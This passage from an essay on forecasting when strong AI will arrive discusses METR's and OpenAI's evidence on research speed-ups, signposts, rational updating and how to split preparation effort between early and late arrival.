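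METR also looked for bottlenecks that might stop progress over the next twelve months and saw no evidence of any significant ones. This finding may matter more than the speed-up for forecasting when strong AI will arrive, because forecasts like Erdil's depend on progress running into limits. But METR's understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as it learned new details, and it was not confident in its conclusion. Zvi notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that conclusion.

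Two versions of an earlier report show how access to private information can sharpen an estimate. In August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but not yet by a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below 2 and added that a factor above 2 seemed plausible. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied 1.97. The added precision mattered because the report was supposed to establish whether Anthropic's models had crossed an early-warning threshold for automated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought those models might plausibly have crossed the threshold.

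Someone who trusts METR can use its conclusion without seeing the evidence, and many forecasters did. But without the evidence, they can't find mistakes like the one titotal found in the AI 2027 model. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish conceded this in a statement printed in full in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), but he stood by the redactions, partly because the details were commercially sensitive. If he is also right that publishing them would help others develop AI faster, releasing evidence about when strong AI will arrive could make it arrive sooner, and anyone deciding whether to seek that evidence should weigh this risk.

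This is a good reason to hide which methods work, but a weaker reason to hide how large the speed-up is. KSL reports that the redactions also limited how METR could communicate its more detailed estimates of the speed-up. Naam calls the secrecy irresponsible in a company that expects AI to double its pace of progress soon. Zvi backs journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena the company. A government may need political effort more than money to get this evidence.

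OpenAI has published more. In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated how often its agents completed research tasks without help:

| Human time the task would take | March 2026 | October 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success also depended on the kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching one, and 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that serve models to users. According to Infobae, OpenAI warned that part of the improvement may come from changes in which tasks researchers delegate. METR's developer trial had the same problem, since people choose what to give to AI based on what they think it can do.

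Even taken at face value, the figures in the free table can support early dates if a forecaster cites the 50% time horizon, or late dates if they cite the 80% horizon. Fitting METR's logistic curve to the two rows, treated as tasks of 2.8 and 5.7 hours, gives a 50% horizon that rises from 51 minutes in March to 2 hours 13 minutes in October, doubling about every five months. On the same curves, the 80% horizon rises only from 13 minutes to 16, doubling about every nineteen months. Two points are too few to fit a curve reliably, and the 80% horizon is far shorter than either task. But Naam also puts it at 16 minutes, after adjusting for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools, and at about nine minutes for Google. He calculates that extrapolations from METR's benchmark are 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google.

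OpenAI also released its internal measurements of perplexity, which is how badly a model predicts text it has not seen before. Zvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* quotes the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who acknowledged that this gives competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position but thought shared safety measures were more urgent. The measurements show little change between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, then a large improvement by GPT-6.2. They cover only the first stage of training, so they miss most of the progress between 2023 and late 2025. However, they are free to outsiders, who could not have bought them at any price a year earlier.

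### Whether timelines research changes plans

Some critics, including campaigners for a pause in AI development and people with long careers in AI policy, doubt that a more precise date is worth much. They argue that better risk assessments, capable people in government and basic safety research make sense whether strong AI is five years away or twenty, and that only extreme differences, such as one year against a hundred, would change what people should do. Advance knowledge can also be hard to use. Even people at OpenAI who confidently expected language and image models to improve greatly between 2020 and 2022 found that knowing this did little to prepare them, because they still had to study the particular systems once they existed.

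If the ministry also had a Plan C that yielded 7 whether AI came early or late, that plan would beat Plan B's 5.6, and the value of perfect knowledge would fall from 3.0 to 1.6. The study that was worth 0.84 would be worth nothing, because C would remain the best plan after either result. A study would have to be right more than 75% of the time to change the choice, and it is hard to name any evidence about AI timelines with that record.

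Defenders of the research doubt that Plan C always exists. A funder comparing an expensive AI project with stockpiling protective equipment against pandemics needs to know how likely the project is to be useful. If it is useful only when powerful AI arrives within ten years, doubling the probability of that doubles what the project is worth spending on. Dates also affect plans that have nothing to do with AI. A technology that needs 30 years to take effect loses more than half its importance for someone who thinks strong AI would make it unnecessary and whose median forecast for strong AI is 20 years away. The critics have conceded that a few such decisions, such as large investments in computing power, are more sensitive to dates than most policy work.

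The two sides also disagree about how much better evidence persuades people, which the ministry's table omits because it covers only one decision-maker. Defenders say that forecasts backed by evidence brought AI to the attention of governments that would otherwise have worked on something else. Critics reply that surveys and prominent experts had already made strong AI this century a respectable possibility, and that a slightly better survey is unlikely to persuade anyone still unconvinced. Their point was fair about whether strong AI might come this century, but it is less convincing about the next two years, since METR's November assessment changed the minds of many people who had long taken the subject seriously.

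Some critics think that attention to dates harms plans. They describe people who drop a project that would do most of its good in 2029 because their median has moved to 2028, and then spend months finding a worse one. If strong AI has a 60% chance of arriving by 2029, the original project still has a 40% chance of reaching its best year, and it may do some good before then. These people are treating a median as a deadline, and a more precise median would not correct that mistake.

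## Updating while waiting

Forecasters can get some evidence just by waiting. Each year that ends without strong AI rules out one possible arrival date, so they have to move the probability they had assigned to that year to later ones.

In early 2026, Kokotajlo gave a 28% chance of arrival during the current American presidential term, as Ord's essay for Forethought sets out. Suppose the term ends in January 2029 and nothing has arrived. The 28% disappears. The other figures keep their proportions but have to add up to 100% again, so the forecaster divides each by 0.72:

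| What the forecaster knows | Current term | Next term | The one after | Later |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early 2026 | 28% | 35% | 13% | 24% |
| Nothing has arrived by January 2029 | 0% | 49% | 18% | 33% |
| The same, and a signpost has appeared | 0% | 65% | 12% | 22% |

When Kokotajlo made this forecast, the median was about four years away. After three years of waiting, it would still be about four years away, just beyond the end of the next term. The original forecast already implied this shift, though it may sound like an excuse. Similarly, someone rolling a twenty-sided die until it shows a 1 always expects to need twenty more rolls, however many they have already made.

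If strong AI doesn't arrive during the current term, how much forecasters should change their minds depends on how likely they thought it was to arrive by then. A forecaster who had given it only a 5% chance would divide their probabilities for later dates by 0.95, which hardly changes them. Non-arrival is also only 0.95 ÷ 0.72, or about 1.3, times as likely on that forecaster's view as on Kokotajlo's, so it would be weak evidence for the first view over the second. It would be 9.5 times as likely on the 5% view as on the view of someone who had given 90%.

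Waiting is therefore a slow way to learn, and Ord thinks it is too slow. He expects the uncertainty to last until strong AI arrives, when only the most knee-jerk responses will be possible.

### Signposts

A forecaster can learn faster from a signpost, an observable event chosen in advance because its probability depends on whether strong AI arrives early or late. The last row of the table assumes the forecaster has seen a signpost that is twice as likely if strong AI will arrive in the next term as if it will arrive later. Doubling the 49% and rescaling so the probabilities sum to 100% gives 65%.

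A signpost's failure to appear is also evidence. Suppose the signpost has a 60% chance of appearing if strong AI will arrive in the next term and a 30% chance if it won't. Its absence would then be 40% likely in the first case and 70% likely in the second, and the chance of arrival in the next term would drop from 49% to 35%. Anyone who plans to move their forecast earlier if the signpost appears has to be willing to move it later if it doesn't.

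Ryan Greenblatt set out some unusually careful signposts for Redwood Research in late 2025. Anthropic was predicting "powerful AI" by early 2027 but had said little about what should happen before then. Greenblatt thought the prediction had about a 6% chance of coming true, and wanted to find out sooner than 2027. He took the AI 2027 scenario, compressed it to 60% of its length, and worked backwards from powerful AI in March 2027:

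| Date | Speed-up of research engineers | Engineering tasks that AI usually completes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| March 2026 | 1.8 times | A day of human work |
| June 2026 | Almost 3 times | Two weeks |
| September 2026 | 5 times | Many months |
| December 2026 | Full or nearly full automation | Practically all |
| *Greenblatt's own forecast for December 2026* | 1.75 times | Nearly a day |

He also wrote down what he would conclude from each outcome. If June looked like the table, he would bring his median for fully automated AI research forward to about mid-2029 and give it a 20% chance of happening before May 2027. If progress was faster than he expected but slower than the table, he would move his forecast earlier and Anthropic ought to move its forecast later, which would bring the two closer together.

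Greenblatt warned that the speed-up might be hard to judge, and it was. In April 2026 Anthropic's staff estimated a speed-up above the table's figure for June, while METR's trial of outside developers had found a far smaller one. Someone choosing between these measurements afterwards could have declared the signpost either met or missed. Naming the measurement in advance, along with the date, would have helped.

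The evidence on task length is clearer, at least for OpenAI. In October its agents still failed at most research tasks that take a person two to four hours. That is well short of a day, let alone many months, and slower progress than Greenblatt expected. On his other indicator, METR found that progress at Anthropic had accelerated far more than he expected.

A result that forecasters expected can still justify a small change to their forecasts, unless they were certain of it. Greenblatt said that if 2026 went just as he expected, he would shift his forecast slightly later, because an ordinary year would remove some of the chance of an extraordinary one.

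### Measuring reality's pace against a scenario

The AI Futures Project tracks a whole story instead of a few signposts. In the method Lifland and Kokotajlo describe, forecasters write a detailed, concrete account of how the future will go, wait, and then check whether events are roughly following it. If they are, the forecasters estimate how fast events are moving compared with the story and adjust the forecast to match.

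The adjustment is a simple division:

expected date = start of scenario + (months the scenario takes ÷ pace)

In August 2026 the team calculated that the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027 if progress continued at 75% of the scenario's pace, and in early 2028 at 60%. Those dates imply that the scenario reaches this milestone about 20 months after its start in April 2025. The team's range for the pace at that time was 70% to 90%, which implies arrival between about February and September 2027.

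The measures behind the 65% from the first full grading, in February 2026, differed widely. *AI 2027* predicted that the top score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. It rose to 74.5%, less than a fifth of the predicted gain. But OpenAI's yearly revenue rate reached about $20 billion, compared with $18 billion in the scenario. Its valuation reached $500 billion four months later than predicted.

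Combining such results takes judgement. Averaging within categories before combining them gave a pace of 58% to 66%, while treating every prediction equally gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Lifland and Kokotajlo preferred the first method because seven of the fifteen predictions concerned computing power, which they considered less informative than AI's abilities. Their reason is sensible, but the choice of method shifts the forecast date by several months.

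Measured progress against a forecast also depends on the baseline. METR's 80% time horizon was growing at 104% of the predicted pace when compared with one trajectory from the team's model, but at 66% when compared with the mistaken graph the team had originally shared. The speed-up of AI research looked far behind schedule mainly because the team had lowered its estimate of the speed-up at the start of the scenario.

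The rise from 65% to 70–90% does not show that progress sped up, because by August the team had dropped its predictions for mid-2025 benchmarks, including the very slow result on SWE-bench. The team also reported some clear misses. The Chinese government had not brought the country's AI projects together by mid-2026, as it does in the scenario, and the team's largest numerical error was in predicting how prominent AI would be in public opinion.

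A more basic weakness is that the first half of a scenario may not test the second half. *AI 2027* mainly claims that automated coding leads to superintelligence within a year. Someone who expects that process to stall could have written much the same account of 2025 and early 2026, so events that match the account are weak evidence about whether it will stall. Greenblatt's comparison of two rival timelines is therefore more informative wherever the two differ.

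The method did commit the team to figures for the end of 2026. In the scenario, AI makes research on AI software 1.9 times as fast by then. The team calculated about 1.7 from METR's November evidence, which is close if the two measures are comparable. But Lifland and Kokotajlo had already warned in February that the year's indicators would probably not show whether a rapid takeoff would begin in 2027.

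### Predictable moves

Non-arrival always pushes a forecast later, so a forecaster can often guess the direction of the next move. This can be rational, but the average move, with each possible result weighted by its probability, has to be zero. In *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith explains why many people are wrong to think that anyone who knows they will move later should do so now.

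His example is someone who is 99% sure who won an election and is about to open a newspaper. This person will almost certainly become one point more confident, but there is a 1% chance that their confidence will fall by 99 points. Kokotajlo's forecast works the same way. It gave a 24% chance to dates after January 2037. By January 2029, that figure had a 72% chance of rising to 33% and a 28% chance of falling to zero, which average to the original 24% (0.72 × 33.3%).

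The rule also limits how much people should expect their estimates to change. The chance that a probability will ever grow *x*-fold is at most 1 in *x*. Someone who gives strong AI a 5% chance of arriving by 2035 should therefore be at least 90% sure that their estimate will never reach 50%. If they think that an impressive enough model would raise it to 50%, and that there is a 30% chance of seeing such a model, their estimate should already be at least 15%.

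Carlsmith writes about the risk of catastrophe from AI, and he thinks people often break the rule because future systems don't feel real to them until they arrive. He describes reading a paper in which 25 AI characters lived in a simulated town and organised a Valentine's Day party. It made him feel more inclined to believe that we live in a simulation, even though a year earlier he would have said that he was very likely to see something of the kind. New AI models probably have this effect on many forecasters, because a demonstration can be startling even when it is exactly on trend.

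Carlsmith doesn't recommend keeping an old estimate just to be consistent. In 2021 he estimated a 5% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070, and he soon more than doubled it. By his own rule, he should have given an increase that large less than a 50% chance beforehand. He thinks the evidence may have justified the change, but also that he may simply have been wrong, in which case it was best to say "oops".

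### Counting the changes of mind

A longer history of forecasts allows a further check. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, compare how much people change their minds with how much they learn. For an event with probability *p*, they define

movement = the sum of the squared changes in *p*

uncertainty = *p* × (1 − *p*)

If someone updates rationally, then on average movement equals the fall in uncertainty. Suppose a person watches two coin tosses and wants to know whether both will be heads. The probability starts at 1/4, so the uncertainty is 1/4 × 3/4 = 3/16. If the first toss is tails, the probability drops to 0 and the movement is 1/16. If it is heads, the probability rises to 1/2 and then goes to 0 or 1, for a movement of 1/16 + 1/4 = 5/16. The two cases are equally likely, so the average movement is 3/16, the same as the starting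 uncertainty.

People who move much more than this are changing their minds without becoming better informed. Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to more than 3,000 forecasters on nearly 300 geopolitical questions, and found that they changed their forecasts 20% too much on average. Those who moved a lot on one question tended to do so on others. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence. If that applies to AI, someone who follows every product launch will probably move too much from week to week, and too little when a report like METR's appears.

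### Metaculus's long fall

Metaculus's date for general AI clearly seems to have moved too much. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* had reported by July 2023 that the date on the harder of Metaculus's two questions moved from mid-2057 to October 2031 within a year.

But the test works on probabilities, and a small change in probabilities can move a forecast date by many years. In 2018, for example, Kokotajlo gave a 30% chance of human-level AI by 2040, and in early 2020 he gave 40%. The AI Futures Project roughly translates these figures into medians of 2070 and 2050, so a rise of ten percentage points moved the median twenty years earlier.

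Augenblick and Rabin prove a more general result about expected values, such as an expected date. However wildly a sequence of expected values swings, there is some situation in which a rational person would very probably produce it. To judge the swings, we need to know how spread out the person's probability distribution was at the time. If Metaculus forecasters gave general AI a 25% chance of arriving by October 2031 when their median was 2057, that chance later doubled to 50%. By Carlsmith's limit, a rational forecaster had at most a 50% chance of making such a change. If they gave it 5%, the limit is 10%.

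Metaculus's estimated date moved earlier for several years, which suggests that its forecasters were slow to absorb the news. But extrapolating that trend would not have worked for long. In about early 2026, the estimate was August 2032, less than a year later than the 2023 estimate. The group of forecasters also changes, so a shift in the estimate may not mean that individual forecasters changed their minds.

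### Later, then earlier

The AI Futures Project's forecasters have moved their AGI forecasts both later and earlier. Kokotajlo's median was 2028 in February 2025 and December 2030 by January 2026. In April, Kokotajlo and colleagues moved their medians about a year and a half earlier, and the team moved earlier again in response to METR's November report.

We can apply the test to the probability of AGI before January 2029. With a median in 2028, Kokotajlo must have given this at least 50% in February 2025. A year later he gave it 28%. If he was back at 50% by November 2026, the total movement would be 0.22² + 0.22², or about 0.10, and he would be as uncertain as when he started. A rational forecaster who starts at 50% should expect a total movement of 0.25 by the time the question is settled, so these two changes would make up nearly 40% of the expected total.

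That is far too little movement to show that anyone updated irrationally. Augenblick and Rabin show that for a single question starting at 50%, a rational person's movement exceeds 2.07 less than 5% of the time, and Kokotajlo would need more than twenty such round trips to reach that level. The comparison is also unfair to him because the team has assumed since August that nobody slows AI down, and part of the return may reflect that change.

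The reasons for each move are more informative. In July 2025 Lifland's median went from 2031 to 2033, partly because of new evidence from METR that AI slowed experienced developers down, and partly because the team had corrected mistakes in its model. In April 2026 the team cut its estimates of how long METR's time horizon takes to double, from 5.5 months to 4 for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Lifland, because new models kept to the faster trend seen since 2024. Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the 80% horizon an Automated Coder would need, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. Carlsmith warns about this sort of change, though the team did say that progress had been faster than it expected.

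Many others changed their forecasts at the same time. According to Wiblin (2026), short timelines spread through the AI world in early 2025, after OpenAI released its first reasoning models, but later that year forecasts moved out further than they had been before those models. In January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said that AGI was five to ten years away. By about the start of June he was saying 2030, give or take a year, as Marcus (2026) pointed out in *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis*.

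To find out whether they overreact, forecasters need many questions with fixed dates, such as "Will an AI do this by June 2027?", and a record of every probability they give. One question about AGI is not enough, because Augenblick and Rabin's main test requires a total movement of at least 3, which a rational forecaster would reach with about a dozen settled questions that started at 50%.

### No fire alarm

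Yudkowsky argued in 2017 that there will be no unmistakable sign that strong AI is near, though some people would rather wait for one. He cited a 1968 experiment in which smoke seeped into a room where students were filling in questionnaires. Of the students who were alone, 75% reported the smoke, compared with only 10% of those sitting with two actors who ignored it. Yudkowsky concluded that people hesitate because they are afraid of looking foolish in front of others. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, but people act on it because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it.

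Eliezer Yudkowsky expected many signs that AGI was approaching, all of them open to dispute, and none that would settle the matter for everyone. He pointed to two historical cases. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he oversaw the first one. If the people who went on to succeed couldn't see it coming, outsiders had little chance. The date depends on what the best-informed people know, and almost everyone else judges by how hard the problem looks to them.

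Yudkowsky also described asking a panel of eminent AI researchers, who had just agreed that AGI was very far off, to name the least impressive thing they were confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, he got two hesitant answers. One was that AI would not score 80% or 90% on a test of working out what pronouns refer to. The best score at the time was 50% to 60%, and within months a new system reached about 70%.

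These two cases were chosen because experts were too pessimistic, so they can't show how often experts make that mistake. Yudkowsky concedes that people also said "fifty years" when flight really was fifty years off, but argues that the problem felt the same to them either way. The history of fission also includes something like an alarm. In August 1939, the year of Fermi's doubts, Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that a chain reaction in uranium might soon be possible. Roosevelt set up a committee even though experts still disagreed, so a government can respond to early signs if the right person points them out.

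The events of 2026 support much of the argument. In January Hassabis said that AI was nowhere near AGI, however many of the mathematician Paul Erdős's problems it solved, because a real AGI could come up with something like general relativity. AI later solved one of the Millennium Problems, but anyone who holds to Hassabis's standard can still deny that this was a sign of AGI. In February a piece in *Nature* argued that AGI had already arrived, and around the start of June Marcus wrote that it was not even close.

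Yudkowsky seems to have overestimated how much embarrassment would stop people from predicting AGI soon. He imagined that, very shortly before AGI arrived, many alarming results might lead sober sceptics to say it was perhaps fifteen years away. Many people with *late* timelines now say ten or twenty years, and the head of a leading AI company has publicly asked the industry to slow down. METR's November report is the nearest thing to an alarm so far, since it came from outside the company and changed many forecasters' minds within weeks. But outsiders could not check most of the evidence, and people who accept METR's conclusion still disagree about what it implies for 2027.

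No one can yet say whether the current signs are a real warning, because that depends on when strong AI arrives. Yudkowsky suggests that people still waiting for a clearer sign imagine that everyone gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving within a certain number of years and agreed on the right precaution to take at that point. If taking it would then feel easy, they weren't hesitating because of uncertainty about the date.

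## Dividing effort between early and late arrival

Anyone who doesn't want to wait for clearer evidence of when strong AI will arrive has to act on a wide probability distribution over arrival dates. Planning as if it will arrive in the median year leads to mistakes even in simple cases.

Suppose someone can start a job now, or first spend two years on a degree that would make them 40% more effective. They care only about the work they do before strong AI arrives, and their median is seven years away. If AI arrives in exactly seven years, the two choices tie, because five years at 1.4 times the normal rate equal seven ordinary ones. But suppose this person thinks that arrival in two, seven and twenty years is equally likely, which leaves the median at seven:

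| AI arrives in | Work done with job now | Work done with degree first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 years | 2 | 0 |
| 7 years | 7 | 7 |
| 20 years | 20 | 25.2 |
| Average | 9.7 | 10.7 |

The degree is now the better choice, because it gains more if AI comes late than it loses if AI comes early.

Planning for the most likely period has the same problem. In his essay for Forethought, Ord points out that in Kokotajlo's early 2026 forecast, strong AI was most likely to arrive during the next presidential term. Someone who prepared only for that term would be unready if AI came sooner and would waste the extra time if it came later. Ord recommends hedging by putting more effort into early arrival than its probability alone would justify, because people will be least prepared then.

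### The allocation rule

How much more depends on how quickly returns diminish. Suppose that each doubling of the effort aimed at a period improves the outcome by the same amount if AI arrives then. Returns are then logarithmic, and a planner with three periods to prepare for wants to maximise

*w*₁ × log(*x*₁) + *w*₂ × log(*x*₂) + *w*₃ × log(*x*₃)

Here *x* is a period's share of the effort, and *w* is the probability that AI arrives in that period multiplied by the usefulness of work aimed at it. A little more effort on a period adds value at the rate *w* ÷ *x*. If that rate were higher for one period than for another, the planner could gain by moving effort across. At the best split the rates are therefore equal, which means that

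share of effort = probability × usefulness ÷ the sum of these products over all periods

Kelly (1956) used the same mathematics in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate* to work out how a gambler with inside information should divide his bets.

Kokotajlo's forecast gives 28% to the current term, 48% to the next two together and 24% to everything later. If work aimed at the current term counts double, the shares are:

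| AI arrives | Probability | Usefulness | Product | Share of effort |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before January 2029 | 28% | 2 | 56 | 44% |
| January 2029 to January 2037 | 48% | 1 | 48 | 37% |
| Later | 24% | 1 | 24 | 19% |

Small errors in the split waste little effort. A planner who forgot the doubling and split effort by probability alone would achieve what the best split could with 95% of the effort, and so would one who gave each period a third. Neglecting a period wastes far more. A planner who put 90% into the middle period, where the median falls, and 5% into each of the others would achieve only what the best split could with 42% of the effort.

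The rule depends on returns being roughly logarithmic. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argues that they often are when nobody knows how hard a problem is. If solving a problem might take anything from £1 million to £1 billion, with every order of magnitude equally likely, then raising spending from £1 million to £10 million increases the chance of success by about 33 percentage points, and so does raising it from £100 million to £1 billion.

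This reasoning fails when people know more about the cost. If part of the job has a large fixed cost, a small budget split three ways may achieve nothing in any period. If each pound does as much good as the one before, the whole budget should go to the period with the largest product. Kelly imagined a gambler whose wife lets him bet one dollar a week but not reinvest his winnings, and concluded that the gambler should put the whole dollar on the best bet.

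### Projects that take years

Ord thinks people who work on AI risk probably put too little into projects that need five years or more, such as founding a research field, building an organisation or completing a PhD. A book, for example, takes about five years from planning to having an effect. Ord gives transformative AI about a one in five chance of arriving within that time, so the book keeps about 80% of the value it would have had if AI were no concern. He almost didn't write *The Precipice*, his 2020 book on existential risk, because he feared AGI was too close, and he now counts it among the best things he has done.

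The answer depends heavily on the forecast. Kokotajlo's median at the time was 2030, so on his view a book begun in early 2026 would keep less than half its value. Ord also recognises that AI safety work may do more good now, while few people do it, and that this can matter more than the risk of finishing too late. He guesses that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it will still be their best option about half the time after accounting for AI timelines, because a person's best option is often several times better than their second best.

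His other examples are Giving What We Can and the field of AI governance. He and the philosopher Will MacAskill launched Giving What We Can in 2009, and more than 10,000 people have joined it. Allan Dafoe was trying to found the field of AI governance ten years ago. Both succeeded, and a fair estimate would also include the organisations and fields that failed, but the calculation for the book doesn't depend on these examples.

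If AI comes late, it will also arrive in a different world. Ord lists what might have changed by 2035:

- Nobody can say who will govern the United States, or what state the country will be in.
- AI may rest on different core technology, since nine years before he wrote there were no large language models.
- A burst bubble may have ruined today's leading companies.
- American export controls may have backfired by giving China 13 years to build its own chip industry, and China may have invaded Taiwan.
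- Unemployment may be in double digits, with public feeling about AI strong enough to allow laws that are unthinkable now.
- People who warned of AI risk may have lost influence.

He concludes that planners should be more open to ideas that wouldn't work today and less keen on ones tailored to present circumstances. They should be slower to compromise their values to please whoever currently runs companies and governments, and should avoid statements that will discredit them if AI comes late. He also recommends spending less time on the daily AI news. Most of this advice would do little harm even if AI comes early. The exception is the advice about pleasing those in power, because the people now in charge will make the decisions if AI arrives in 2027.

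### The case for favouring early arrival

Greenblatt replied to Ord that most people should focus on early arrival. He gave full automation of AI research about a 25% chance within two and a half years and 50% within five. He also thought work aimed at early arrival does more good, because fewer people are doing it, it is easier to target since less will have changed by then, and the danger is greater if AI comes early. He thought this work also tends to remain useful if AI comes late, while work aimed at late arrival is less useful if AI comes early.

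The allocation rule can show why it matters how many people work on each period. The table above treated today's effort as all the effort there will ever be. Suppose instead that today's workers have 100 units, and that people in the 2030s will add 50 units of their own aimed at the last period. Of the combined 150 units, that period deserves 19%, or about 28, so it will get more than enough without any help. Today's workers should put nothing into it and divide their effort 54 to 46 between the first two periods. (A planner who allows for future workers in this way shouldn't also raise the "usefulness" of early work on the grounds that it is neglected, which would count the same thing twice.)

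Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, built this argument into a model. He compared AI that arrives within 20 years with AI that arrives 20 to 70 years away, and calculated the value of a little extra work on the first relative to the second as

ratio of probabilities × ratio of relevance × (total work on late arrival ÷ total work on early arrival)

Relevance is how well people can tell today what will help. The median estimates from researchers at his institute were 0.22, 1.5 and 10. Their product is 3.3, so by these estimates work aimed at early arrival was about three times as valuable as work aimed at late arrival, even though the researchers thought early arrival was less than a quarter as likely.

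His first model assumes that work done today has no effect on how much others do later. He then tried a (second) model in which today's work attracts more work, so that adding 1% to all the work ever done on a problem permanently raises the total by 1%. Under that assumption, only the ratio of past work matters, for which the median estimate was 3. That gives 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, which makes work on late arrival about one and a half times as valuable as work on early arrival.

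Cotton-Barratt thought the truth lay between the two. The individual estimates varied so much that swapping one researcher's for another's could reverse the conclusion. Even in the first model, combining all the lowest estimates gives a ratio of about 0.1, and combining all the highest gives about 150.

### Which assumptions decide

The two models differ only in whether today's work leads to more work later. Ord (2014) had already used this distinction in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* to decide what to do first. People see distant threats less clearly, so specific research done decades ahead may address the wrong problem, and he thought it could easily be worth less than a tenth of the same research done later. Building a movement, gaining skills or correcting a mistaken strategy brings benefits for longer if it happens early, and could then be worth ten times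 as much. He therefore recommended general preparation over the next decade and more specialised research after that.

At the time, Ord relied on a survey in which the median expert gave roughly human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2040. For someone who now expects such AI in 2027 or 2028, the same argument favours specialised work, because the threat is close enough to see and there is little time left for efforts to grow.

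The growth of money is easier to model. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) modeled a single funder who can spend now or invest and spend later. If the safety problem was hard, the best plan was to spend about 35% of the money each year with a median arrival date of 2030, and roughly 5% with a median of 2050. Cook and Corlouer estimated that funders concerned with AI risk were actually spending 3% or less. Saving for late arrival while expecting early arrival made sense only in unusual cases, such as when success is very unlikely now but a few decades of preparation would sharply improve the odds. The return on waiting is also uncertain. The paper named the FTX Foundation as an important funder, and less than three weeks after it came out, the cryptocurrency exchange FTX filed for bankruptcy.

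Greenblatt's point about danger can support focusing on either early or late arrival. Delaney notes in *What timelines to act on* that if catastrophe is unlikely overall, most of the risk probably comes from unusually early arrival, so effort should go there. But someone who thinks catastrophe is almost certain may see hope only if AI comes late. Both views make sense if extra effort helps most when the outcome is most uncertain. On a logistic (S-shaped) curve, the benefit of a little more effort is proportional to *r* × (1 − *r*), where *r* is the chance of catastrophe. This is 0.25 at 50%, 0.09 at 10% and less than 0.05 at 95%. A little more effort would therefore help less with an early arrival that has a 95% chance of catastrophe than with a late one that has a 10% chance.

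The value of preventing an AI takeover also depends on how good the future would be afterwards. In Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), MacAskill and Mia Taylor compared full automation of AI research in 2027, 2035 and 2045. They estimated that the future without a takeover would be 30% to 50% more valuable with a 2035 date than with 2027. They feared that a small group would seize power if AI came very early, and that authoritarian governments would have more influence if it came late. On their estimate, cutting the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 case would do as much good as cutting it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 case.

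MacAskill and Taylor think experienced researchers who can start at once might well manage this. Funders probably can't, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well in a year or two, so they should focus on dates nearer 2035. For people trying to improve the future *after* a takeover has been avoided, MacAskill and Taylor tentatively recommend planning for dates like 2045. They stress that these are rough guesses. Taylor's figure for the value of the 2035 future was four times MacAskill's, and both think 2027 might have ranked first if they had made the estimates on another day.

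Much of the remaining disagreement is about probability. Under the allocation rule, early arrival deserves at least half the effort if work aimed at it is (1 − *p*) ÷ *p* times as useful as other work, where *p* is the probability of early arrival:

| Forecast | Probability | How many times as useful early work must be |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Greenblatt: AI research fully automated within five years | 50% | 1 |
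| Kokotajlo: top-expert AI before January 2029 | 28% | 2.6 |
| Greenblatt: AI research fully automated within two and a half years | 25% | 3 |
| Ord: transformative AI within five years | 20% | 4 |

If "early" means within five years, Greenblatt could recommend putting half the effort into early arrival without any of his arguments about usefulness, while Ord would need work on early arrival to be four times as useful. Their forecasts are for different milestones, but the gap is still large. A threefold advantage is plausible, and it would also reverse the choice about the degree. If work counts three times as much when AI arrives in two years, taking the job now scores 11 on average, against 10.7 for the degree.

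Some long-term work has to start now even if early arrival deserves most of the effort. A larger future workforce can take over research that is easy to postpone, but it can't go back and spend ten years training students or building an AI safety field in China. MacAskill and Taylor make this point, and it seems the best reason not to leave preparation for late arrival entirely to later researchers.

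### When no single distribution is trusted

All these calculations need probabilities, but a ministry that doesn't trust any probability estimates can use rules that work without them. These rules can be applied to the earlier choice between two plans. Plan A, a crash programme, yields 10 if AI comes early and 2 if it comes late. Plan B, which is slower, yields 0 if AI comes early and 8 if it comes late.

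Maximin, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed, picks the plan whose worst result is best. Minimax regret, which Leonard Savage proposed in 1951, picks the plan whose largest regret is smallest, where regret is how much worse a plan does than the best plan for the case that occurs. Plan A's regret is 8 − 2 = 6 if AI comes late, and Plan B's is 10 if AI comes early.

| Rule | Plan A | Plan B | Choice |
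| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maximin (worst payoff) | 2 | 0 | A |
| Minimax regret (largest regret) | 6 | 10 | A |
| Expected value with a 30% chance of early arrival | 4.4 | 5.6 | B |

Plan A has the higher expected value only if early arrival is more than 37.5% likely. The two cautious rules favour it at any probability, even one in a million, which is the usual objection to them. Maximin also depends only on each plan's worst outcome. If Plan B's value under early arrival were 2.1 instead of 0, maximin would favour B, even though A would still be much better if AI came early.

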